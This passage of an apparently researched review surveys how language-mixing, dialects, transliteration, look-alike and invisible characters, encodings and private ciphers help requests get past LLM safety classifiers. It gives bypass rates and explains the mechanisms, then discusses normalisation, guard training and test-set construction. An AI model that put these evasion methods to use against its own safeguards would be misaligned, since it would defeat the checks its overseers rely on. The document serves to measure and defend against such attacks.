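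Mustafa and Wu found that 18 of the 27 safety test sets they reviewed made no allowance for dialect or mixing. The count is approximate, because their two raters agreed only a little better than chance on this criterion before they tightened its definition.

### What the 46.7% figure means

The best-known result on code-switching comes from *Code-Switching Red-Teaming* (Yoo, Yang and Lee, 2024), which introduced a test called CSRT. The researchers used GPT-4o to combine the ten language versions of each MultiJail request into one, which contained words from about eight languages on average. They sent the combined requests to ten models and had GPT-4o grade the answers. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet, two versions of Llama 3, two Mistral models and three versions of Qwen 1.5. The paper's main finding is that mixing languages produced 46.7% more successful attacks than English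 alone.

The table gives percentages of all requests for the six models with full results, with averages added.

| Model | Unsafe, English | Unsafe, Javanese | Unsafe, mixed | Understood, English | Understood, Javanese | Understood, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 15.4 | 19.0 | 29.5 | 94 | 68 | 65 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 21.0 | 26.0 | 89 | 59 | 67 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1.3 | 8.9 | 3.2 | 95 | 62 | 80 |
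| Llama 3 8B | 16.3 | 28.6 | 33.6 | 97 | 55 | 78 |
| Qwen 1.5 7B | 20.5 | 41.1 | 46.7 | 90 | 68 | 85 |
| Mistral 7B | 18.1 | 37.2 | 43.2 | 91 | 67 | 70 |
| Average | 14.2 | 26.0 | 30.4 | 93 | 63 | 74 |

Mixing roughly doubled the bypass rate in these six models. The average rose by 16 percentage points, or 114% in relative terms, and every model's rate rose by at least 90%. The reported increase of 46.7% matches neither average, and Yoo and colleagues don't explain how they calculated it. The English average is 46.7% of the mixed average, so the figure may be that ratio, mislabelled as an increase. (Qwen's bypass rate on mixed requests also rounds to 46.7%.)

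Most of that rise came from using Javanese alone, which brought the average to 26.0%. Mixing added about four points. The models also understood the mixed requests better than the Javanese ones. Assuming they gave unsafe answers only to requests they understood, about 41% of understood requests drew an unsafe answer in both Javanese and mixed language, compared with 15% in English. That would mean the mixed requests drew unsafe answers slightly more often than the Javanese ones because they were easier to understand.

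Claude 3 Sonnet was the exception, with a lower bypass rate on mixed requests than on Javanese ones. Yoo and colleagues suspect that Anthropic had trained it on the English prompts used to build MultiJail, most of which came from Anthropic's own data.

A follow-up test on GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B included mixtures of only two languages, which are closer to everyday use than mixtures of eight. The two-language requests drew more unsafe answers than requests in one language, but fewer than larger mixtures did.

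Other tests of mixing give quite different rates. Lemofouet and colleagues cite one in which the bypass rate for GPT-3.5 reached 67%, more than twice the rate in CSRT. These models are all at least two years old, so the comparison between kinds of text is more useful than the rates themselves.

### Casual speech and regional languages

People also depart from the standard language without mixing in another one. In *IndoSafety*, Azmi, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on 500 prompts, each written in formal Indonesian, colloquial Indonesian and three regional languages. Software drafted the colloquial and regional versions, and native speakers corrected them. The table gives the percentage of answers that GPT-4o judged unsafe for the six models tested in at least one regional language.

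| Model | Formal | Colloquial | Javanese | Sundanese | Minangkabau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-LION v3 9B | 11.0 | 14.0 | 25.0 | 25.8 | – |
| Sailor2 8B | 40.2 | 32.8 | 39.2 | 35.6 | – |
| SeaLLMs v3 7B | 7.2 | 9.2 | 14.0 | – | – |
| SahabatAI 9B | 13.6 | 19.8 | 26.6 | 34.8 | – |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 10.0 | 11.0 | 11.6 | 19.2 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 7.2 | 9.4 | 12.0 | 13.6 | 9.6 |

Some models gave substantially more unsafe answers in the regional languages, but colloquial Indonesian made little difference, although Mustafa and Wu summarise these results as substantially higher rates in both. Across all ten models, the average rate of unsafe answers was 13.9% in formal Indonesian and 15.1% in colloquial, and most of the differences for individual models are small enough to be chance. The clearest increase was in SahabatAI, a model built for Indonesian, which gave 68 unsafe answers in formal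 Indonesian and 99 in colloquial. Sailor2, the least safe model overall, gave fewer unsafe answers in colloquial Indonesian than in formal.

Models produced much more hateful output in Singlish than in English, but only in some tasks. *Toxicity Red-Teaming* (Hu, Hee and colleagues, 2025) introduced SGToxicGuard, which tests models in English, Singlish, Chinese, Malay and Tamil. When asked to reply to a hateful remark without examples to imitate, most of the six models seldom replied with hate in any language. When the task was to turn a hateful statement into an engaging social media post, hateful output averaged 11% in English, 43% in Singlish and 45% in Tamil. For GPT-4o mini, it rose from 1.5% in English to 32.2% in Singlish.

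Singlish takes most of its vocabulary from English, so it is surprising that its results in this task are close to Tamil's. Some of the gap may come from the test itself, because the sets of statements differ between languages and GPT-4o mini produced some of the output it judged. Tuning models for Southeast Asian languages gave no consistent benefit, since both the lowest and highest Singlish rates (17.6% and 59.6%) came from such models. Singlish isn't always hard for classifiers, as the RabakBench scores showed.

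### South Asian languages in Latin letters

*IndicJR* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested 12 models in 12 South Asian languages, including Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Urdu. Writing these languages in Latin letters appeared to make attacks less successful. Reported attack success was 75.5% for prompts in native script, 41.6% for prompts in Latin letters and 48.8% for prompts with some lines in each. Latin letters lowered the success rate in all 12 languages, by between 23 points (Tamil) and 43 points (Urdu).

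However, these figures are poor evidence that Latin letters make models safer. The prompts in this comparison asked for harmless tasks using text from Wikipedia, with the kind of pushy instructions that attackers use. The model had to fill in a form stating whether it complied, refused or abstained, and compliance counted as a successful attack. The success rate therefore fell whenever a model refused a harmless task or filled in the form wrongly because it couldn't follow the text.

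The form itself seems to have caused many refusals. Without any pushy wording, GPT-4o refused 65% of harmless tasks when it had to use the form and none when it could answer freely. The lower success in Latin letters could therefore reflect false alarms or confusion. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri did not compare scripts on openly harmful requests. They also used a transliteration program to produce their Latin text, so its spelling is more regular than what people type.

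### Why mixing might weaken safeguards

Mixed text could get past safeguards because it is unfamiliar, because the signs of harm are spread across languages, or because a service sends it to a filter for the wrong language.

Unfamiliarity with such text plays some part. The models in the CSRT table understood fewer mixed requests than English ones, and Mustafa and Wu note that filters designed to stop statistically unusual text also block nearly all harmless mixed messages. Sabadin and colleagues found that a much larger guard model did no better than a small one on Hindi in Latin letters, which also suggests that unfamiliarity matters.

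But confusion alone tends to make answers useless rather than harmful, as it did for Qwen3 in Yoruba. GPT-4o mini's behaviour in Singlish also suggests that something besides confusion is involved. When Hu and colleagues added two examples of hateful posts to the prompt, the model's rate of hateful output fell from 32.2% to 0.4%, perhaps because the examples made the purpose obvious. It evidently understood Singlish well enough to avoid writing hate. Four of the other five models produced more hate when they had examples to imitate.

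The most direct evidence on scattered cues comes from Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations*. They mixed English into ten languages, with about 60% of each question in the other language, and tested three open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. On questions about widely recognised harms, the average bypass rate rose from 9% to 68% for Phi, from 28% to 49% for Llama 3.1 and from 18% to 72% for Mistral. The baseline was English, so these rises reflect both the mixing and the use of another language.

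The researchers then estimated how much each word in a question influenced the answer, ranked the words by influence and compared the ranks:

drift = 1 / (rank in English) − 1 / (rank in mixed text)

A word that falls from first place to fourth has a drift of 1 − 1/4, or 0.75, and any positive value means the word lost influence. When only the mixed question drew a harmful answer, words associated with harm tended to lose influence. In one question that mixed Hindi and English, the influence score of the word for "damage" fell from 0.92 to 0.33, while that of "sites" hardly changed. Two other key words lost more than half their influence even though they stayed in English. The language around a word may therefore matter as much as the language of the word itself.

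This fits the idea of scattered cues but doesn't prove it. Words that matter for a refusal may matter less for a full answer, so their loss of influence could result from the unsafe answer rather than cause it.

Misrouting can't explain the failures of the open models in these studies, because nothing sorts their input by language. It is an additional risk for services that detect the language first. Suppose that a service identifies the language correctly in 80% of mixed messages, that the right filter misses 10% of forbidden requests and that the wrong filter misses 60%. (These numbers are invented.) The overall miss rate is

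0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60% = 20%

This is twice the miss rate of the right filter, although both filters work exactly as before.

*X-Guard* (Upadhayay and Behzadan, 2025) describes a guard that sends English text straight to a classifier and translates other languages into English first. If it recognises that a message contains questions in several languages, it translates them one at a time. It classified 83% of 100 such messages correctly, half of them harmful, compared with 62% for Llama Guard 3. The comparison doesn't show how much translating the questions separately helped, because the two systems were also trained differently and only X-Guard translates at all. The test messages also mixed whole questions, which are easier to separate than a sentence that switches language halfway through.

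### Gaps left by the training data

Translation software normally writes each language in its official script. If a developer translates English training data into Hindi, the output is in Devanagari, so the classifier may be trained on almost no Hindi in Latin letters. The wording of translated text can also be too standard. Upadhayay and Behzadan machine-translated their data into 132 languages, and they acknowledge that this limits how well X-Guard handles native slang and culture-specific harms.

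Yoo and colleagues made a second version of CSRT, translated by GPT-4o instead of people. The six models understood more of these requests (85%, against 74% for the human translations), but their average bypass rate was lower (26%, against 30%). The researchers suspect that the human translations contained more slang and indirect wording, which models less readily recognise as harmful. A developer that both trains and tests a classifier on machine translations could therefore overestimate how well it handles the way people write.

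Even so, a model doesn't always need training data in every variety. Azmi and colleagues fine-tuned Sailor2 on 2,014 prompts with safe answers, all in formal Indonesian, and the model then gave fewer unsafe answers in every variety they tested.

| Variety | Unsafe before (%) | Unsafe after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Formal Indonesian | 40.2 | 7.0 |
| Colloquial Indonesian | 32.8 | 5.8 |
| Javanese | 39.2 | 9.0 |
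| Sundanese | 35.6 | 9.0 |

This is good evidence that safety training can carry over to related varieties that a model already knows. Some of the improvement may be over-caution, since the test had no harmless prompts that sound dangerous. We also learn little about transliteration from this result, because people normally write all four varieties in Latin letters. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would train the same classifier with and without Latin-letter Hindi and compare the two versions' errors on messages that Hindi speakers had typed themselves.

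## How do classifiers cope with encoded or altered text?

Classifiers cope well with altered text when software can restore the original first, and much less well when it can't. But a restoration step that removes disguises in English can delete meaningful parts of words in Persian, Vietnamese or Yoruba.

### One word, several readings

A person, a tokeniser and a language model can each process the same string differently. A person barely notices one odd letter. A tokeniser works on the numbers that computers store for characters, and these differ for the Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а" even though the letters look identical. The model receives only the tokens. The table shows how four kinds of change affect the word "library".

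| Change | Example | What a person sees | What the classifier receives | Can software undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible encoding | 108 105 98 114 97 114 121 (the standard number of each letter) | A row of numbers | Number tokens, with no trace of the word | Yes, exactly, if it recognises the code |
| Look-alike character | librаry, with a Cyrillic "а" | "library" | Fragments around a foreign letter | Usually, with a table of look-alikes |
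| Invisible character | lib▯rary, where ▯ marks a character that the screen doesn't show | "library" | Two fragments with something between them | Yes, by deleting it |
| Changed spelling | libary, liiibrary | A misspelt "library" | Unfamiliar fragments | Only by guessing |

*DeBERTa-ConPara* (Mady, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared three language models with different tokenisers. All three tokenisers broke words with look-alike letters into pieces.

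Altered text can cause false alarms as well as misses. On *SinoGlyphBench* (2026), a test of altered Chinese characters, the accuracy of 12 models fell by about six percentage points on average, and both kinds of error rose.

A more extreme case comes from software that estimates whether a machine wrote a text. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) set the thresholds of nine such detectors so that each flagged about 1% of human writing. They then added invisible characters to the human texts. One detector flagged 98% of the altered texts, while four flagged almost none. These rates don't carry over to content-policy classifiers, but the detectors process text in much the same way. The people affected may not know that their text is unusual. *Institutional Books* (2026), which describes a collection of digitised books, reports that the software that turns scanned pages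 into text sometimes inserts invisible characters.

### How much damage a capable model can read through

Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) wanted to stop exam candidates from pasting questions into chatbots. In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, they inserted one, two or three invisible characters after every visible character in school-level maths problems. With one insertion per letter, the word "the" became six tokens. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved.

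| Model | Clean text | One invisible character per letter | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4 | 88.5 | 80.0 | 70.6 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 96.3 | 82.2 | 61.0 | 32.8 |
| Qwen3 235B, with reasoning | 96.4 | 79.8 | 52.2 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3 30B, with reasoning | 95.6 | 57.5 | 7.0 | 2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.6 | 10.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

DeepSeek-Reasoner still solved most of the problems when three quarters of the characters were meaningless. Llama 3.1 70B did almost as well on clean text but failed nine times out of ten when just one character was inserted per letter. A model's score on clean text is therefore a poor guide to how well it reads damaged text.

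Zhuo and colleagues also gave models clean problems cut into single-character tokens, to separate the effect of broken words from that of the added characters. Qwen3 32B's score fell only slightly, from 95.6% to 93.0%. The 8-billion-parameter version fell from 93.2% to 86.8%, and the 0.6-billion version from 58.9% to 24.0%. This is a problem for small classifiers, because developers build guard models on the 0.6-billion version.

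A guard model that outputs a single word has a further handicap, because it can't write out a cleaned version of the text before judging it. Even with its reasoning mode off, Qwen3 30B first wrote out a cleaned version of the problem in two thirds of its answers to problems with one insertion per letter. It solved about 50% of the problems when it did this and 33% when it didn't. Instructing it to remove the meaningless characters before solving the problem raised its overall accuracy from 43.4% to 66.0%. A service could let its classifier clean the text first too, but every check would then take longer.

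The gap can also grow while the classifier stays the same. Suppose a classifier misses 60% of forbidden requests under some disguise, and the assistant model answers every request it understands. If the assistant understands 10% of them, the share of maths problems Llama solved with one insertion per letter, the bypass rate is 6%. If it understands 88.5%, as DeepSeek-Reasoner did, the bypass rate is 53%. A company that upgrades its assistant model should therefore retest its classifier on altered text.

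By the same arithmetic, a weak assistant model gets some protection from failing to understand altered text, much as Qwen3 did in Yoruba. This protection increases with the length of the text. When Zhuo and colleagues put a long, irrelevant introduction before each problem and altered that too, the accuracy of Qwen3 30B without reasoning fell from 43.4% to 5.2%. Newer models can probably understand more heavily altered text than these could. However, the study used maths problems, and a model that can decipher a harmful request may still refuse it.

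Using a large model as the classifier should narrow the gap, though performance still depends on how the text is altered. In *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026), one such classifier missed no requests written with look-alike characters, but missed up to about 10% of requests in other encodings.

### Normalisation step by step

Normalisation converts text to a standard form before the classifier scores it. The details vary, but a full version has four steps.

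1. Software converts characters to their standard forms. Unicode, the standard that gives each character its number, defines several of these. The form called NFC only merges different ways of storing the same character, such as "é" stored as one character or as "e" plus an accent. NFKC, the compatibility form, also replaces stylistic variants, so the wide letters in "ｌｉｂｒａｒｙ" become ordinary ones. It can change the meaning, because 10² becomes 102.
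2. Software replaces look-alikes. NFKC leaves the Cyrillic "а" alone because it is a separate letter, not a variant of the Latin one. No normal form merges such pairs, as *Stringalign* (2026) explains, so Unicode publishes separate lists of characters that people may confuse.
3. Software removes format characters, which are invisible and control things like line breaks, joining and the direction of writing.
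4. Software looks for standard encodings, decodes them and passes the result to the classifier. The decoded text may need the first three steps again.

Services can easily overlook decoding. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) describes an input scanner for AI agents that make payments. The scanner caught look-alike and invisible characters on its own but needed an extra decoding step for two common encodings.

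In Polish, normalising altered text restored most of the performance a classifier had lost to the alterations. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, put a normaliser in front of a small safety classifier and altered 520 forbidden prompts in six ways. On the unaltered prompts, the classifier's F1 averaged 49.6 out of 100 across five categories of harm.

| Alteration | F1 without normaliser | F1 with normaliser | Predictions changed without it (%) | Predictions changed with it (%) |
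|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike letters | 47.7 | 49.6 | 5.5 | 0.0 |
| Digits and symbols for letters | 41.5 | 47.1 | 7.1 | 2.4 |
| Added spaces | 40.9 | 48.5 | 10.0 | 2.4 |
| Repeated letters | 29.6 | 47.6 | 14.6 | 3.0 |
| Missing accents | 48.6 | 48.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Several changes at once | 34.3 | 42.6 | 12.4 | 7.8 |
| Average | 40.5 | 47.3 | 8.7 | 3.0 |

The normaliser recovered about three quarters of the lost F1 without retraining. However, Górski and colleagues wrote both the alterations and the program that reverses them, so an attacker who studied the normaliser would probably evade the classifier more often. All 520 prompts were forbidden, so the test can't show whether normalisation causes false alarms.

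Shill and Nandi measured how completely cleaning restores an altered text. After they removed invisible characters, 97% of the documents matched the originals exactly, and the share of human texts that the detector flagged fell from 98% back to 1%. When they instead replaced about a fifth of the words with synonyms, cleaning restored none of the documents, because synonyms are ordinary words and there is nothing for a normaliser to correct.

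### Where normalisation damages text

A longer list of look-alike characters is not necessarily better. Shill and Nandi compared a table of 47 pairs, chosen to match the substitutions they expected, with Unicode's full list, which has 1,861 entries that map to plain Latin characters.

| | Short table | Full Unicode list |
|---|---|---|
| Substituted characters removed | 61.8% | 98.0% |
| Unaltered documents changed | 3% | 15% |
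| Detectors with more false alarms on unaltered human text | 0 of 9 | 4 of 9 |

The full list did more harm because it treats many ordinary characters as look-alikes of each other and can replace a capital "I" with another character of the same shape. These documents were in English, but in Russian or Greek, most of the characters that such a list replaces are the correct letters. A more careful rule would replace a letter only if the rest of the word is in another script.

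Removing every format character is also safe in English but not in every language. The Persian word for "libraries", کتابخانه‌ها, contains an invisible character that stops two letters from joining. Without it, the word becomes کتابخانهها, which looks wrong to a Persian reader and may give the classifier different tokens. Several Indian scripts use the same character, and a matching one that joins letters, to control how consonants combine. *Institutional Books* notes that the invisible space, which a filter might treat as suspicious, marks possible word breaks in Thai, Burmese, Khmer and Japanese. These languages don't put visible spaces between words.

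Some normalisers also strip accents, which can turn one word into another. In Vietnamese, *thư* (letter), *thử* (try) and *thứ* (used in ordinal numbers) all become *thu*, which means autumn. In Yoruba, *ọkọ* (husband), *ọkọ́* (hoe) and *ọkọ̀* (vehicle) all become *oko*, which means farm. Unicode classes many Hindi vowel signs as combining marks, the same broad group as accents, so a badly written rule can delete vowels too. Górski and colleagues chose not to guess at missing Polish accents, and their classifier lost only one point of F1 when the accents were absent.

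Services can limit the damage by keeping the original text alongside the normalised copy. *Institutional Books* does this for a different purpose. It publishes text with only conservative changes and uses a heavily normalised copy to find duplicate passages. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends that services compare the two versions, log what the normaliser removed and test whether the classifier and the assistant model tokenise unusual characters in the same way.

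A difference between the versions is weak evidence of evasion, however, because much ordinary Persian text would differ. Scoring both versions and flagging a request if either exceeds the threshold increases false alarms. If each version has a false alarm rate of 1% and the errors are independent, the combined rate is 1 − 0.99², or about 2%. The real increase would usually be smaller, because the two versions of most messages are nearly identical.

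### Cleaning the request but not the training data

Normalising the training data as well means that the classifier always gets the same kind of text, but Mady and colleagues found that it can also remove altered examples from the data. They trained detectors of machine-written text on data that included RAID, a collection in which each human article appears in a dozen altered versions. Normalisation turned some of these versions back into exact copies of the original, and the team's software then deleted the duplicates. In a sample of the data, this removed 35.4% of the RAID rows, including all the examples with look-alike letters, invisible characters or extra spaces.

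The table gives the percentage of machine-written texts that each detector caught with its threshold set for a 1% false alarm rate. The test included both altered and unaltered texts.

| | Test text left as it was | Test text normalised |
|---|---|---|
| Training text left as it was | 93.8 | 96.6 |
| Training text normalised | 79.5 | 94.5 |

Normalising only the training data gave the worst results. The detector then caught 11% of texts with look-alike letters and 1% of those with invisible characters. Training on the original data raised these figures to 86% and 74%, and normalising the test text as well raised both to 97%.

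Each figure in the table comes from a single training run, and three runs of one configuration differed by up to 10.7 points. The best combination's two-point advantage over normalising everything could therefore be chance, though the drop to 79.5% is harder to explain by chance. All the texts were in English, and the normaliser stripped accents and every format character, so it would need changes before a multilingual service could use it. Keeping altered examples in the training data should still help content-policy classifiers, because it gives them some exposure to changes that the normaliser fails to undo.

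### Training on altered text

Altered training examples can create the same bias as foreign-language ones if they are all forbidden. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) tried to avoid this by altering both forbidden and permitted examples. Their guard model, released in September 2026, has no normaliser. It is a version of Qwen3 0.6B trained on 464,092 Russian and English examples, about 39,000 of which are copies altered in one of eight ways.

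The team then tested it on Russian requests with eight alterations, five of which it had been trained on. The table shows the overall result and the results for five alterations that people also make by accident or habit.

| Russian requests | False alarm rate (%) | Miss rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 5.3 | 4.1 |
| All lower case | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| All capitals | 17.3 | 7.0 |
| Russian in Latin letters | 13.1 | 8.1 |
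| Typed with the keyboard set to the wrong language | 26.2 | 12.5 |
| Rewritten informally | 10.7 | 30.7 |
| All eight alterations together | 13.9 | 12.3 |

Both error rates were about two and a half to three times as high on altered text. The model wrongly flagged one in four harmless requests typed in the wrong keyboard layout, though all the harmless requests in this test were on sensitive subjects. Its miss rate was highest when the team rewrote requests informally, a change that was not in its training data and that no normaliser could reverse.

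Training a classifier on one alteration doesn't seem to help it with others. When Oblakov and colleagues removed the wrong-keyboard examples from the training data of an earlier version of their classifier, its miss rate on that alteration rose from 36% to 63%. Software could reverse this mistake almost perfectly, so a normaliser might help, but they did not test one with the classifier.

They also failed to reduce misses on altered text and false alarms at the same time. Over six rounds of additional data and one change of training objective, a drop in one repeatedly came with a rise in the other. Every version had 0.6 billion parameters, so the cause could be either the data or the model's size. A comparison with other guards on the same altered requests suggests that size matters.

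| Guard model | Parameters | F1 | False alarm rate (%) | Miss rate (%) | Typical time per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | 0.6 billion | 85 | 13 | 13 | 14 ms |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6 billion | 81 | 12 | 21 | 37 ms |
| Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | 89 | 5 | 15 | 153 ms |

HiveTraceGuard-Pro caught more than the other guard of its size, with a similar false alarm rate. The large Qwen3Guard missed slightly more than HiveTraceGuard-Pro and took about ten times as long, but raised far fewer false alarms. Oblakov and colleagues built this test set and used it while developing HiveTraceGuard-Pro, which gives their model an advantage.

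The English results are weaker. HiveTraceGuard-Pro had a false alarm rate of 15.9% and a miss rate of 20.6% on ordinary English requests from Aegis-2.0, another developer's test set. It caught 91% of the forbidden prompts in SimpleSafetyTests, another English set, while the four guards it was compared with each caught 99%. The team did not test altered English text, so it is unknown whether training on altered examples helped with such text.

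### What several layers still let through

A competition at the 2024 SaTML security conference tested layered defences against determined attackers. Some teams tried to stop a language model from revealing a secret, and others tried to extract it. The organisers accepted 44 defences, and 35 teams broke at least one of them in a total of 137,063 chats, according to *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (2024).

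In the doctoral thesis *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Maloyan (2026), who won a prize in the attack track, used the competition data to test a three-layer defence. It combined instructions to the model, a conventional text-filtering program and a second language model that acted as a filter. Together, the layers cut the attack success rate from about 90% to between 15% and 25%. This is a large improvement, but it may not stop an attacker who can keep trying.

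Some successful attacks changed the form of the text by presenting a request as computer code, replacing characters with numbers or splitting words. Maloyan concludes that normalisation, which converts text to a standard form, can deal with all of these. It doesn't help against attacks that persuade the model that a forbidden request is part of a legitimate task, because their text is already in that form. For those, the thesis recommends strictly separating the service's instructions from the user's text. No combination of filters in the experiment stopped every kind of attack.

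The competition used GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which are now old, and guarding a secret differs from enforcing a content policy. A filter on answers can search for a known secret, but advice on fraud, for example, has no single string to search for. The finding that probably does carry over is that more capable models were more vulnerable to elaborate requests because they followed complex instructions and code better, while simple requests worked on the weaker ones.

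Normalisation also can't help when a model has been fine-tuned on a private code, because the model can then read and write text that an outside classifier cannot read. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) examines this problem.

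## How is a multilingual safety test set built?

A multilingual safety test set is a collection of prompts in several languages, each labeled as forbidden or permitted. Its builders decide what counts as harm, where the text comes from and who checks the labels. Those choices affect every miss rate and bypass rate measured with the set.

### One harmless question, stage by stage

The table shows one test item, "How do I kill a Python process?", at each stage of a careful build. A programmer might ask this when a Python program has frozen. Builders vary the order, and many skip some stages.

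| Stage | What the builders do | The Python question |
|---|---|---|
| Choose harm categories | Write down what the policy forbids | Violence is on the list, so the set also needs items that only sound violent |
| Write or collect prompts | Ask people, reuse older collections or generate text with a model | A programmer writes it in English |
| Produce each language | Translate, adapt or write afresh | A translator writes a Spanish version |
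| Check the meaning | Ask a second person to compare the versions | A Spanish-speaking programmer confirms that it is still about software |
| Label | Ask several people or models to judge each item | Permitted |
| Add harmless look-alikes | Pair forbidden prompts with permitted ones that share their words | It goes next to a forbidden question about killing a person |
| Validate with native speakers | Ask whether the text sounds natural and the label is right | They may prefer the wording that programmers really use |
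| Report by language | Publish both error rates for each language | A flag on the Spanish version counts as a false alarm in Spanish |

This item is most likely to be mistranslated, because "kill" and "Python" each have more than one meaning. Three possible Spanish translations show how the meaning can vary.

| Spanish version | Meaning | Effect on the test |
|---|---|---|
| ¿Cómo mato un proceso de Python? | How do I kill a Python process? | Harmless, and still alarming at first glance |
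| ¿Cómo cierro un programa de Python? | How do I close a Python program? | Harmless, but too mild to provoke a false alarm |
| ¿Cómo mato a una pitón? | How do I kill a python? | A question about killing an animal, with a label that says "permitted" |

As an invented example, suppose a Spanish test set has 200 items meant to be harmless, but bad translation has turned ten of them into questions the policy forbids. A classifier that wrongly flags 5% of the other 190 and rightly flags all ten will appear to have a false alarm rate of nearly 10% (19.5 out of 200). Overly mild translations cause the opposite error, making a classifier that flags too many harmless requests appear to have a low false alarm rate.

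Many builders check translations by translating them back into English, but that check could easily miss a translation that confuses Python, the programming language, with the snake. The mistranslation comes back as "How do I kill a python?", which differs from the original by only one word and one capital letter. A Spanish speaker would notice the problem immediately.

For *MrGuard* (2025), a multilingual guard model, native speakers rated translated items from 0 to 2. An item scored 2 if the translation kept its meaning and its label still applied, 1 if only the label still applied, and 0 if the label no longer applied. Under a policy that forbids harming animals, the three Spanish versions would score 2, 1 and 0. Average scores ranged from 1.75 to 1.98, though each language had only one rater.

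### Translate, adapt, write or generate

Translation is the simplest way to cover many languages. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built MultiJail this way in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*. They took 15 harmful English prompts from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and 300 from an Anthropic collection of conversations in which people had tried to draw harmful answers from a model. They kept only the first sentence of each conversation, which may have removed some context. Native speakers then translated all 315 prompts into nine languages, three from each resource tier. A separate group of native speakers checked a random sample, with a target pass rate of over 97%.

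MultiJail is good for comparing languages because it has the same 315 prompts in each one, but it covers only harms that English speakers thought of. XSafety reduces this problem slightly. According to *All Languages Matter* (2023), XSafety's builders ran the prompts through Google Translate, then had professional translators proofread them and change details that did not suit the target language. Over 99% of the items in a 10% sample passed inspection. Changing details makes the text more natural, but the test is then no longer exactly the same across languages.

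*LinguaSafe* (Ning, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of about 45,000 items in 12 languages, some of them native text and the rest translated or adapted from English. For the adapted items, Google Translate or a language model writes a first draft. A model then estimates the draft's quality, checking among other things whether local references make sense and whether the harmful intent has survived. Poor drafts are rewritten, and people review the results.

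Ning and colleagues inspected random samples of the adapted Bengali and Malay items to see how much this helped. Plain machine translation had errors in 71% of the Bengali items and 36% of the Malay ones, and the full process cut these figures to 12% and 3%. That is a large improvement, but about one Bengali item in eight still had something wrong with it. (Ning and colleagues also list MultiJail among the machine-translated sets. In fact, Deng and colleagues used machine translation only for a pilot study of 15 prompts in 30 languages.)

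A test set needs no translation if native speakers write the prompts. In *AraSafe*, Mubarak, Mohamed and Hawasly (2025) recruited 110 Arabic speakers, who wrote more than 120,000 prompts over three months. Two experts labelled a random sample of 12,141. About 90% of the sample is harmless because the writers asked about topics ranging from grammar to sport. This makes it much closer to real traffic than a set made only of dangerous requests, but some kinds of harm are rare. Only 22 prompts are requests for misinformation and 29 for explicit content.

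These prompts also differ somewhat from ordinary traffic. The writers knew they were testing language models, and one of their assigned topics was safety, for which they had a list of sensitive subjects to try. They could write in their own dialects, but an automatic dialect detector classed 84% of the sample as Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written variety. Of the 110 writers, 74 came from Egypt. A test set written by native speakers can therefore still contain little everyday language and have few writers from most of the countries where people speak the language.

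Chua and colleagues built RabakBench, the Singaporean set on which 13 moderation systems scored so differently, mostly with language models and had people check the output. They started with 553 Singlish forum comments, another 495 that they had rewritten as requests, and the 293 hard cases from their automated search. A person removed any generated text that made no sense or did not match local usage. The team then compared six language models with six human experts on 50 texts and used the votes of the three models that agreed best with the experts to label all 1,341 texts.

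Singapore-based language professionals chose or wrote 20 example translations each for Chinese, Malay and Tamil over three rounds of review. GPT-4o mini then translated the whole set, guided by the examples closest to each text. Finally, language experts rated a sample on a five-point scale, and the machine translations into Chinese and Malay scored within 0.2 points of the human-verified ones.

| Method | Example | Size | Strength | Weakness |
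|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | MultiJail | 315 prompts in each of 10 languages | The same test in every language | Only harms found in the English source |
| Adaptation | LinguaSafe | About 45,000 items in 12 languages | Local references and idiom | Costly review, and errors remain |
| Native authorship | AraSafe | 12,141 prompts in Arabic | People's own wording, mostly harmless | Few examples of rare harms, no second language to compare |
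| Generation with human checks | RabakBench | 1,341 texts in each of 4 languages | Cheap enough for a small team to repeat | Models' blind spots can enter the text and the labels |

A developer needs the same prompts in both languages to test whether Swahili speakers get weaker protection than English speakers, but needs prompts written by Swahili speakers to learn what those speakers might be exposed to. A developer who uses both kinds should report the results separately, because otherwise a gap between languages could just reflect a different mix of prompts.

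### Starting from laws or from successful attacks

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ML-BENCH&GUARD*, built ML-Bench from 17 laws, draft laws and official guidelines on AI rather than from a collection of prompts. They used GPT-5 to extract the safety-related rules from each document, one article at a time and in the original language. They then grouped the rules into harm categories for each language and used models to write prompts that break each rule.

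Every basic forbidden prompt has a permitted twin with the same subject but a different intent. In an invented example, if a rule protected customers' privacy, the forbidden prompt might ask for a list of their home addresses and the permitted one for advice on storing addresses lawfully. A classifier that reacts only to the subject will get one of the two wrong. Abdullahi and colleagues built their African test in the opposite order, with experts writing the questions first and a model then deriving rules from them.

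ML-Bench used five language models to label its items and kept only those on which at least four agreed. This removes doubtful labels, but probably also many of the borderline cases that are hardest for classifiers. The first version covered 14 languages, and human annotators agreed with 94.3% of the labels in a sample of 50 items per language. The current version, renamed BabelSafe, covers 13 language settings.

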